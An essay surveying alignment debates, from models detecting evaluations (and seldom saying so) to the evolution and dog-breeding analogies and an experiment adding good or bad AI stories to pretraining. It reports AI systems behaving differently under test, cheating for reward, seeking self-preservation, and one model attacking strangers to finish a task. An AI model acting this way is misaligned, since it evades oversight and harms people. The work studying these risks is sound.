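If tests look exactly like reality, the AI can't tell which it is in, so it either misbehaves in the test, where its developers catch it, or behaves well in both. If it can tell them apart, it can pass every test and still act badly afterward.

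Current models have become good at telling tests from real use, or at least at suspecting a test. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that frontier models often say they think they are being tested. They may also suspect it without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent.

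Anthropic also looked inside its models for signs that they suspected a test. For its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated behavior tests, and an AI judge scored each transcript. The judge linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test, so a model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything. But developers who don't know the effect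 can't tell how far to trust a good result. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment the chance that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

These findings are strong evidence against Noosphere89's conclusion about the models that companies build, but weaker evidence against Millidge's full proposal, which nobody has tried on a frontier model. Millidge proposed training an AI on synthetic text, so that it would learn only about the world its designers describe. Today's models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including some about how researchers test AIs.

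But an AI trained on false information needs correcting before it can do useful work, and Millidge allows for a final phase of training on real data. Once the AI learns the truth, it may also work out which of its earlier opportunities were traps. Developers would then have tested a model with different beliefs from the one they release.

Making tests and reality harder to tell apart can also backfire. The calculation assumes that an AI unsure whether it is being tested will be careful because it fears getting caught. During the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 was in contact with real people but often reasoned that they were simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. If a model treats harm in a simulation as harmless, making reality look more like a simulation gives it another excuse to cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior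 as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

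## The case that today's good behavior comes from imitating people and may not last

Steven Byrnes shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about where AI is heading. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he put the chance of disaster at about 90 percent. But he thinks optimists are largely right about the language models people use now. He argues that these models mostly behave decently because they imitate people, and that this decency usually isn't a front for something worse. He expects it to weaken if developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also thinks a different kind of AI will eventually overtake language models, and he expects that kind to lack this decency from the start.

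### How predicting text becomes behavior

When a pretrained model writes, software picks each token using the model's own predicted probabilities:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | x₁, …, xₜ ; θ)

The model therefore outputs whatever it predicts will come next. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes points out that human brains can't work this way. A brain predicts a friend's speech as sounds but produces its own speech by sending commands to muscles, and no simple rule converts one into the other. People imitate each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing an admired friend do it, but be put off by seeing an enemy do it.

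Byrnes offers this in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a model can predict drunken talk without getting drunk. He thinks Yudkowsky has in mind human prediction, where a person expects something and then decides separately what to do about it. A base model has no built-in step for making that separate decision, so the habits and desires behind human writing carry over into what it does. Cohen and Hutter go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the objections they answer involve a subroutine inside the imitator, and such a subroutine is still the main way this reasoning could fail.

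The imitation is also imperfect. Training text includes fiction and raw data as well as descriptions of ordinary human conduct, and models sometimes extend what they have learned in ways no person would. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks and the death threats made by Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot.

### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation

Byrnes attributes about 99 percent of a current model's competence to pretraining. He illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to correctly answer a hard request for a proof. The gain at each stage can be measured in bits, as log₂(probability after ÷ probability before), so each bit is a doubling of the probability.

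| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on problems software can check | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95 percent of the gain, a little less than Byrnes's figure. He also gave Liron Shapira some real evidence, a paper which found that a model without this last kind of training, given a thousand tries, usually finds the answers that the trained model gets on its first. A thousandfold improvement is about 10 bits. Byrnes warned that researchers outside the big companies may not be studying the latest methods. The balance has also been shifting. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a move away from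 ever larger pretraining, which had grown a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, toward large amounts of reinforcement learning.

This arithmetic is better evidence about abilities than about values. If a model cheats 1 percent of the time after pretraining, fewer than 6 bits of information are enough to make it cheat half the time. Byrnes himself describes later training as favoring some pretrained patterns over others, and human writing contains many examples of cheating to imitate. A small amount of reinforcement learning could change the kind of character a model acts as, even if it added almost nothing to the model's abilities.

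### Learning what to want from reward

Byrnes asks readers to imagine seeing a man, Ahmed, queue and get ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, and might join if they already wanted some, but they wouldn't start wanting to do as Ahmed does or to see him treated fairly. Most people do start wanting these things, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social rewards.

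Like that observer, an AI that learned only from reward could understand people very well and use the knowledge to get what it had learned to want. Byrnes calls such an AI a "ruthless sociopath", which he means as an intuition, not a technical term. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that algorithms built to maximize an objective turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In one harmless example, an older game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

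Byrnes worries most about AI that would learn the way he thinks brains do, by planning and from reward, and would keep changing its own connections as it worked. He thinks it would be more like MuZero, a program that learned to play games by reinforcement learning, than like a language model. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he asked Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay if the most powerful future AI turned out to be trained in a substantially different way from current language models. He stressed that they could do this without conceding that AI is hard to control, though they would need a new argument.

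### How reinforcement learning could wear decency away

Byrnes also thinks language models could lose their decency without any change of paradigm. Suppose that after pretraining a share n of a model's behavior is nice and stays nice, while a share s is nice only until betrayal pays. The rest is visibly bad or incoherent. If training favors the two nice kinds by factors wₙ and wₛ, their ratio afterward is

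s′/n′ = (s/n) × (wₛ/wₙ)

Training on human feedback removes much of the visibly bad behavior. Byrnes assumes that it doesn't change the ratio of conditional to lasting niceness, because the two look the same to raters. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute this, since they think raters' mistakes already favor a model that wants approval. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks rewards success by whatever means, so it may favor conditional niceness (wₛ > wₙ). If conditional niceness began a thousand times rarer and each round of training favored it by 10 percent, it would catch up after about 73 rounds. Designers can push the ratio the other way by penalizing cheating, if they catch it.

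Byrnes compares this to an exchange rate, with developers giving up some trustworthiness for more competence. His evidence in 2025 was mostly reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Some of this behavior came from faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, which he expected developers to fix. He doubted that the loss of trustworthiness would fall to zero, since an AI could pursue almost any goal better if it secretly copied itself and gathered resources. By 2026 he thought companies had worked out how to limit the damage from the "little sprinkling" of reinforcement learning they used. That concession favors Belrose and Pope, at least for small amounts of reinforcement learning.

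Byrnes's longer-term argument is about AIs that go far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have developed new sciences. No human text could have told them which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to keep ideas that led to good results by some measure, and that the longer they did so, the more it would dilute what they had learned from people. Without such a measure, he expects errors to accumulate until the AIs became less capable.

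A commenter objected that people invent things without being ruthless, so an AI that imitated people well enough could learn to invent as they do. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to a completely different subject. His case depends heavily on that limit. In the interview he conceded that language models can already do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess. If imitation lets them do much more than he expected, developers have less need for the training he fears, though they may still use it because it works.

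### Whether designers know what to reward

Belrose replied that the case for control holds for any AI whose developers use an optimizer that directly changes its network's connections, not just for language models. Calling people an AI's "innate reward system" was supposed to mean only that they use such an optimizer. An AI that keeps learning after release may be less stable, Belrose said, but instability should hurt its abilities as well as its values. Before being alarmed, Belrose would want a specific reason to expect much more damage to values than to abilities, in ways that developers couldn't notice during training and testing.

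Byrnes partly agrees, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he gives this as a reason for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He expects programmers to design an AI's rewards themselves, which leaves one step fewer between them and the AI's desires than there was between evolution and people's desires. But they still have to write a reward function, and he says nobody knows one that would stop a powerful AI of this kind from trying to kill everyone. Belrose's reply shows that designers can apply a correction under many training methods, but not that they will know which correction to apply.

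One way to train an AI is with a reward model that has learned from human judgments. Byrnes thinks this works in language models because developers apply it lightly, penalizing the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. An AI that had to learn all its behavior from reward would need much stronger training, and he expects it would learn to avoid getting caught misbehaving.

Byrnes has also considered letting reward shape an AI's desires only up to a point. With too much shaping, the AI's desires match the reward function so closely that they reproduce its mistakes. But if designers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI, turn it into a strong desire and stop further changes, the AI may not know how to apply it to possibilities nobody has considered. People facing such possibilities can consult their social instincts again. A commenter doubted that AIs and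 people differ so much here, because Claude already reasons quite well about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from its training. Byrnes accepts that current models are basically fine in this respect, and again attributes this to imitation.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual change. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he suggested that developers would probably build a MuZero-like AI with language models as components, and that many current safety techniques would carry over. In that case, some of what the language models learned from people might survive, depending on how much influence they kept in the larger system.

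### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his essay on human-like motives shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks it plausible that current training gives AIs rather strange motives, but he doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it must. He thinks concepts such as honesty are more likely to end up in models' motives because models learn them so early. He also notes that fairly basic training on feedback has produced good behavior that extends reasonably well to new situations. Most of the serious misbehavior he had seen served recognizable ends, such as finishing a task, rather than a bizarre long-term goal. This is evidence against very alien motives, though AIs can also do a lot of harm for familiar reasons.

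He argues more broadly that strange motives need not be fatal. He accepts that if an AI reshaped the whole future to suit its own goals, those goals would have to be almost exactly right. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse any chance to seize control. An AI could refuse because it rejects the act itself, much as a person may refuse to steal without working out the long-term effects. He compares AIs with strange motives to image recognition software, which is reliable enough for many uses even though it misidentifies some altered pictures that would not fool a person.

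Carlsmith admits that such an AI might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover, and that it is harder to predict how strange motives will apply in a new case. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that an AI with an aversion to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor that shares the aversion. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people to refuse power if their motives are strange, and would want to stop doing so quickly.

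Byrnes agrees that an AI can care about more than outcomes. But reinforcement learning usually rewards outcomes, so an AI that passes up a forbidden shortcut may score lower than one that takes it. The refusals Carlsmith depends on will last only if the reward makes up the difference.

### What each view predicts as reinforcement learning grows

Suppose developers train copies of one pretrained model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and test each copy in unfamiliar situations. All sides would expect trouble if the training tasks reward cheating, so tasks without known loopholes are a better test. If Belrose and Pope are right, the copies should stay decent however long the training lasts, and developers should be able to correct any that go wrong by retraining them with better rewards. Byrnes would expect fewer problems than with tasks that reward cheating, but he would still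 expect the copies to become somewhat less decent as training for success continues.

Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to expect a steady decline in good behavior. They don't think pretraining gives a model human motives that it could later lose, and they would expect even a copy with little reinforcement learning to have odd drives behind its good behavior. A sharp rise in ability might then expose those drives. Byrnes's view would gain support over theirs if copies with little reinforcement learning reliably acted on human values even when doing so somewhat hindered their goals.

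Carlsmith hopes that AIs' good behavior will keep extending to new situations at least as well as it has so far, until AIs can do much of the work of making their successors safe. AIs pursuing strange long-term goals against their instructions would be stronger evidence against this hope than AIs cutting corners to finish a task.

Comparing successive commercial models is a poor substitute for this experiment, because developers change the pretraining text, the rewards and the safety training all at once. No result from language models would settle Byrnes's claims about an AI that never learned by imitation, since he expects its values to depend entirely on a reward function that nobody has written yet.

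## How AI training differs from the process that formed human values

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with the evolution of the human species, while Pope prefers to compare it with one person growing up. The comparisons suggest different outcomes because few people care about spreading their genes, but most come to care about much of what their upbringing rewarded. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge gives designers a practical reason to study human values. He doubts that researchers can always separate the method of aligning an AI from the values they want it to have, and hopes that a better account of human values will suggest better methods.

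### Genes build brains, but gradient descent changes the network itself

Evolution works on two levels. Write g for a person's genome, e for everything the person experiences, and b for the adult brain:

b = Learn(g, e)

Natural selection makes g more or less common according to how many descendants b helps to produce. It never edits b. AI training has one level, because gradient descent changes the network's weights θ directly:

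θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) measures how the loss responds to each weight, and η sets the step size. Pope argues that evolution affects a person's values only through the genome, so someone who already knows that person's learning system, inborn rewards and upbringing would learn nothing more about those values from the history of selection.

Evolution could hardly have given humans a desire for genetic fitness. Carlsmith argues that early humans had no concept of fitness for a motive to attach to, whereas AIs do have a concept of what they are trained toward. Pope adds that selection can favor only traits that vary. If no ancestral human ever thought about fitness, none was more inclined than another to value it, so selection could not favor valuing it.

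Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked with Pope, thinks the genome could not have supplied such a concept itself. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes can attach a reward to signals that arrive at a predictable place, for example through a circuit wired to the eye that responds to cute faces, but that where a brain stores its idea of death or family depends on experience. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit connected to the place where sighted people store the idea of "person" would miss it in them. Yet blind people care about others too. Turner put the chance that genes can access several concepts of this kind at about 3 percent.

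A later reviewer of the essay thought it overlooked older brain circuits. Circuits for fear and hunger predate the cortex, and newer brain areas learn partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. The thought of a stranger with a weapon therefore sets off fear without genes having to specify that thought. Another reader suggested that genes could encode something like a few compressed pictures of trees and attach a reward to whichever cells responded to them most strongly. Turner accepted that the essay should have discussed the older circuits, but wanted evidence that genes reach abstract concepts through them. If they do, AI designers would have a working example of simple rewards becoming attached to complicated ideas.

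Evolution and AI training work at different levels, so one explanation of why people don't pursue reproductive fitness doesn't apply to AIs. This difference doesn't solve the problem of competing motives, because a model learns about both honesty and raters' approval from the same text.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety and psychology, objects to the premise that evolution optimized people for fitness at all. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 of them. A gene variant for light wings is present in two copies in 36 moths, in one copy in 48 and in none of the other 16. The breeder breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each chosen moth contributes 100 sex cells. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600:

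fitness of light = 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45
fitness of dark = 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers only measure how strongly the breeder favored them. In nature, the favored trait keeps changing. Soot from English factories gave dark moths better camouflage, and light moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

On this view, selection gave people a mixture of desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still act on all of these. Contraception then looks less like a sudden break with the past. Foragers have long kept their families small, sometimes by infanticide, and the Aché of Paraguay killed about one child in five. In a 2022 survey, 78 percent of people either had children or wanted them. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further, measuring evolution's success by the number of gene copies.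 By that measure humans are an enormous success, whereas the outcome people fear from AI would score zero.

But a count of gene copies measures results so far, and results can be good without the matching motive.

A commenter who still found the comparison useful told Sotala that the argument doesn't depend on new desires appearing, because old desires have different consequences in new surroundings. Some desires are also abstract enough to produce unprecedented behavior. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but for almost all of history nobody could have eradicated a disease, as people eventually did with smallpox. Sotala accepts this. He rejects only the stronger claim that human history gives a strong reason to expect an AI's behavior to become unrecognizable, and he seems right to. Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to that claim, since a small drift in an AI's behavior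 would not kill everyone.

### A billion steps of learning for each step of selection

Yudkowsky expects AI's abilities to leap suddenly, as human abilities did late in our evolution. Alignment researchers call this a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in ability after which the AI no longer behaves well. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that would not apply to AI.

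Suppose that a brain updates itself twice a second, which Pope considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

In the same period, selection makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population. In most animals, nearly everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The human leap therefore came from retaining some of the huge amount of learning that used to be lost in each generation. AI developers have no similar source of gains, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large network and very little to search for better learning procedures.

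Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions. Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast if AIs help develop better AIs or collect their own training data. AI companies now use their models for a growing share of that development work. Pope expects these feedback loops to be less abrupt than the leap in human capabilities, and thinks researchers can experiment on them as they develop.

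Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubts the biology behind this argument. Many animals pass on things other than genes, for example through imitation or by altering the places where their young will live, as beavers do with dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of the neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which looks like a lot of brain capacity to devote to copying. If evolution had such channels all along, it would be odd for so much of their capacity to go unused. Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a new kind of search, which took off once some threshold was passed. In his toy example, an ancestor gains a large advantage by repeating exactly 128 bits of a spell. Progress would jump when somebody found the right string, even though the ability to pass on information already existed. A reader replied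 that dams and imitation are poor substitutes for speech, because they show how to do something without explaining why it works.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objected to Pope's logic. He argued that if human abilities had grown steadily for millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI, so the opposite history has to count as at least some bad news. He also thought that AIs improving other AIs sounded a lot like people teaching their children, which was Pope's own explanation for the leap in human abilities. He saw no reason the faster process had to be a billion times stronger to cause trouble. It might only have to be strong enough to escape the slower one.

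Mowshowitz is right that the title of Pope's essay claims too much. Still, the essay considerably weakens the argument from speed, because it gives a plausible cause for the leap, and ordinary pretraining lacks that cause. The figure of 100,000 is much less certain, since it depends on a guess about how much learning survives each generation and on the assumption that every brain update is worth at least as much as a step of selection.

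More recent training methods bring back a little of the two-level structure. Models now write long chains of reasoning on hard problems, and a single score at the end may decide what training reinforces. A reader of Pope's essay wondered if this made evolution a better comparison again. Another answered that training can still adjust the weights in response to the reasoning itself, whereas selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also doesn't start again from nothing after each problem. These differences hold for current models but would shrink in the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which keeps changing its own connections while it works.

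Pope also disputes that modern people show how good behavior can fail in a new environment. He argues that each child learns from scratch in the surroundings it is born into, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, rather than one system trained on the savanna and then released into cities. Mowshowitz takes little comfort from this, because if the result depends so heavily on the details of each run, developers who keep changing their data and methods can't assume that the next model will turn out like the last.

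### What dogs show

A 2026 essay compares AI training to dog breeding because people do the choosing in both. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as designers choose a model's text and tasks. Over roughly ten thousand years, breeding produced dogs that respond to a human face with a burst of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and that have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormone than wolves. Most modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression.

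The changes in hormones are the most encouraging part, because they suggest that breeders altered what dogs feel as well as how they act. Breeders did this without understanding genes. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that designers can likewise shape AI without being able to read most of what goes on inside a network. They add that breeding without understanding genes sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene made a new variety of potato poisonous.

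Gradient descent has some advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent computes a change to every weight from each batch of examples. A language model can also describe in detail what people want from a companion, while a dog's genes contain no such idea. In the breeding essay's example of such an idea affecting behavior, some models recognize that a distressed user is expressing an irrational belief and gently steer the person back toward reality. When models feed the delusion instead, the essay attributes this to a different training goal, which was to please the user.

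Dogs are weak evidence about AIs that surpass people. No dog understands what its breeder is selecting for, so none can behave well just to get through the selection. Breeders also began with wolves, which already lived in social groups and formed attachments, so we can't infer that breeding would produce affection in an animal without those traits, such as an octopus. Dogs could also like people without sharing their aims. The essay gives the example of superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with owners who would play with them more. Its remedy is to improve abilities and values together, but this works only while the breeders can still tell what the dogs are aiming at.

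### Whether competition among developers is itself natural selection

Even if each developer chooses its AI's values carefully, competition might favor AIs with different values. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI already meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems vary, new ones resemble older ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI never to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it should usually win more business, and other companies will copy it.

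An equation that Hendrycks cites, due to the geneticist George Price, shows what the dispute is about. When successors copy their predecessors exactly, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

If AIs that are more willing to break rules leave more copies and successors, the covariance between that willingness and the number of copies and successors is positive, and the average willingness rises. If customers and regulators reject rule-breakers, the covariance is negative and the average falls. Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some selection happens, but they don't determine whether the covariance is positive or negative.

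Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts from this broad sense of natural selection to a narrower one, in which nobody does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but selection by people has often produced docile ones, and so far people decide which AIs to build, copy and withdraw. Developers also borrow freely from each other and redesign whole systems at once, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild. Competition hasn't always made other industries less safe. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition would lower its standards.

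However, customers may not notice that an AI has manipulated them, or may enjoy the flattery, whereas an air crash is hard to hide and everyone knows whose plane it was. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful as well as by being useful. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that understood how it was being selected could hide its selfishness, but reply that this assumes it was already selfish. For this to count as natural selection, they argue, selfishness would have to grow over many generations of AI without designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

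That is a fair answer to the claim that AIs will evolve instincts like those of wild animals, but the two philosophers acknowledge that it covers only part of the danger. They leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown, and they warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AIs for killing. Mythos 5 attacked strangers to finish a task that somebody had given it, which didn't require an instinct for survival.

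Both sides agree that AIs would face the kind of selection Hendrycks fears if they went "feral", like domestic animals that escape human control and choose their own mates. Feral AIs would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent AIs might prefer to plan their own development, in which case the outcome would depend on what those AIs already wanted.

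### Learning values within a lifetime

Pope thinks growing up is a better comparison for AI training than evolution, mainly because a person's brain changes its own connections in response to errors and rewards, as a network does in training. Also, the human species evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up, and researchers can watch it happening now. In 2022 Pope assigned roughly 60 percent of the useful evidence about how training targets relate to learned values to human learning and 4 percent to evolution. Most of the rest went to machine learning itself and to fields such as economics. Pope later added that the weights had shifted a long way toward results from machine learning.

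People largely value what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without any, and Pope doubts that giving this person enormous power would change that. But people don't pursue reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family. A model might similarly come to care about the honest acts its designers rewarded, and not about the score. Or it might come to care about something else that usually accompanied the reward.

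Nobody chose the rewards that a human brain is born with. Humiliating someone can feel good, and so can cheating successfully, which is partly why raising children is hard work. The reward system also changes on a biological schedule. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* gives the example of sex drive, which rises at puberty through development rather than learning. AI designers can leave cruelty out of the rewards if they recognize it when it comes up, and the breeding essay speculates that this might produce models that behave better than people do.

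Pope's billions of cases are also less independent than they look, since nearly all of those people were born with much the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky's reply about animals that grow thicker fur in the cold is strongest on this point. Human childhoods show how different upbringings affect learners with human reward circuits, but they provide little evidence about how the same upbringings would affect a learner with other rewards. Language models may avoid this problem by imitating people who had those circuits, as Byrnes thinks they do, but then their decency comes from imitation and not from learning the way humans do.

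There may also be a bias in which values people have. A commenter in the same debate observed that evolution had to rely on values a brain could learn from frequent feedback, such as those about food, love and revenge, and concluded that alignment should be easy. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety and philosophy, asked how this explained people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cares about the enormous number of future lives that humanity might fail to create, a concern on which no childhood provides regular feedback. Designers also want AI systems to learn some things that human life seldom teaches, such as accepting shutdown calmly, so the ease with which children learn to love their parents may be a poor guide to how easily AI systems would learn them.

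### How much of human values comes from data

Noosphere89 claims that 80 to 90 percent of human values come from data, meaning a person's experiences rather than their genes. Noosphere89 reasons that training data affect an AI model far more than the choice of architecture or optimizer does, and thinks brains are similar enough to neural networks for the same to hold in people. If that is right, and if AI values also depend mostly on data, then designers who control the data control most of what shapes those values.

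*The heritability of human values* (2022) brings behavior genetics to bear on a related theory by Pope and Turner, in which values grow out of simple reward circuits and a lifetime of learning. Behavior geneticists often study twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, researchers can estimate a trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences:

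h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Each r is the correlation between twins' scores. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.23, heritability is 0.44, which is close to typical for personality. Most of the remaining variation comes from experiences that siblings don't share and from measurement error, and growing up in the same home explains little of it. Estimates for values and social attitudes vary more but are often substantial too.

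Noosphere89's figure is about where values come from, which heritability doesn't measure. Genes are the reason people have two legs, for example, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because nearly all the differences come from accidents and illness. A fondness for one's own children could be equally inborn and barely show up in a twin study, because almost everyone has it. Twin studies would count heavily against the figure, at least for personality, if it were about differences between people.

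High heritability can mislead in the other direction. Turner replied to the genetic objection by pointing out that mathematical skill is heritable, although genes surely don't encode algebra. Genes may instead affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. Heritability also depends on the population. If every child had the same upbringing, heritability would rise because upbringing could no longer explain any of the differences between people, even though it would still shape each child as much as before.

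People take in far more information through their senses than they inherit in their genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, for a total of around 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. But a small set of reward circuits can determine which experiences come to matter, just as a short scoring rule can change what a model learns from a huge set of tasks. Genes and experience act on each other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a person's values comes from each.

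Researchers can train copies of the same network on different texts with the same rewards, or on the same texts with different rewards, and compare how far their values differ. Nobody can ethically run that kind of experiment on children, changing one influence on their values while holding another fixed.

### What survives of the comparison

Human evolution still produced capable minds that don't want what it selected for, though part of the cause has no counterpart in AI training. The comparison somewhat supports the worry that a mind's motives can stay the same but have very different consequences once it gains new options. It gives much less support to the expectation that an AI's good behavior will collapse all at once.

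The part of the evolution analogy that holds up best, that training can produce behavior its designers did not intend, hardly depends on evolution. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The designers had wanted it to find the cheese, but it did what training had reinforced, which one of Sotala's readers took as a sign of how predictable training is. Had the designers noticed that the cheese was always in the same place, they could have prevented the mistake by moving it around during training. The strongest reason to expect designers to do better than evolution is that they can notice such problems, while evolution had no one to notice them.

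Human childhood, like evolution, is a limited guide to how a network will behave. For instance, models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior sometimes start behaving badly in general, and nothing in childhood clearly corresponds to that. Pope came to think that experiments on the models themselves are better evidence than any comparison, and the breeding essay reaches the same conclusion.

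## Whether pretraining text shapes how a model behaves

Pretraining text includes much writing about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, suggested that this writing could make models misbehave. If so, a powerful model that learns to predict blog posts about how powerful models will probably have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. The idea fits Byrnes's view that language models mainly imitate their training text, in which fictional AIs often act badly.

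Several readers replied that nobody could keep a capable AI ignorant of deception for long, and that an AI helping with alignment would need to know how alignment can fail. Turner answered that the hypothesis concerns what a model is inclined to do, not what it knows. A model could learn all about deception from spy novels without expecting AI assistants to deceive. Another reader thought Turner was making too much of fiction. Researchers had found that the training text that most influenced one model's talk of self-preservation was a passage about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the next most influential text suggested to this reader that the model would have understood self-preservation anyway.

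Turner did not want people to stop writing about AI risk, because developers could change how they train models and a few authors censoring themselves would make no difference among trillions of tokens. Anthropic had already found that training a model on documents about reward hacking, in which AIs cheat to earn a high score, led it to cheat. Turner wanted to know whether such effects would stay strong if the text were scattered at random through ordinary pretraining data. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical".

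### Adding good and bad examples to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by pretraining four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Only the text about AI differed. The baseline model trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, the researchers removed every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The other two models trained on the ordinary text with about 1 percent synthetic documents added, all about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

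The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from blog posts, interviews and textbooks about AI safety. In one of them, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. Every question has two options, and the misaligned one would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, other AI models had written thousands of matching documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms ranging from news articles to film plots. The remaining 1,503 had no matching documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

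| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped just as much on questions without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorized answers. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by six points on questions with matching documents and not at all on other questions.

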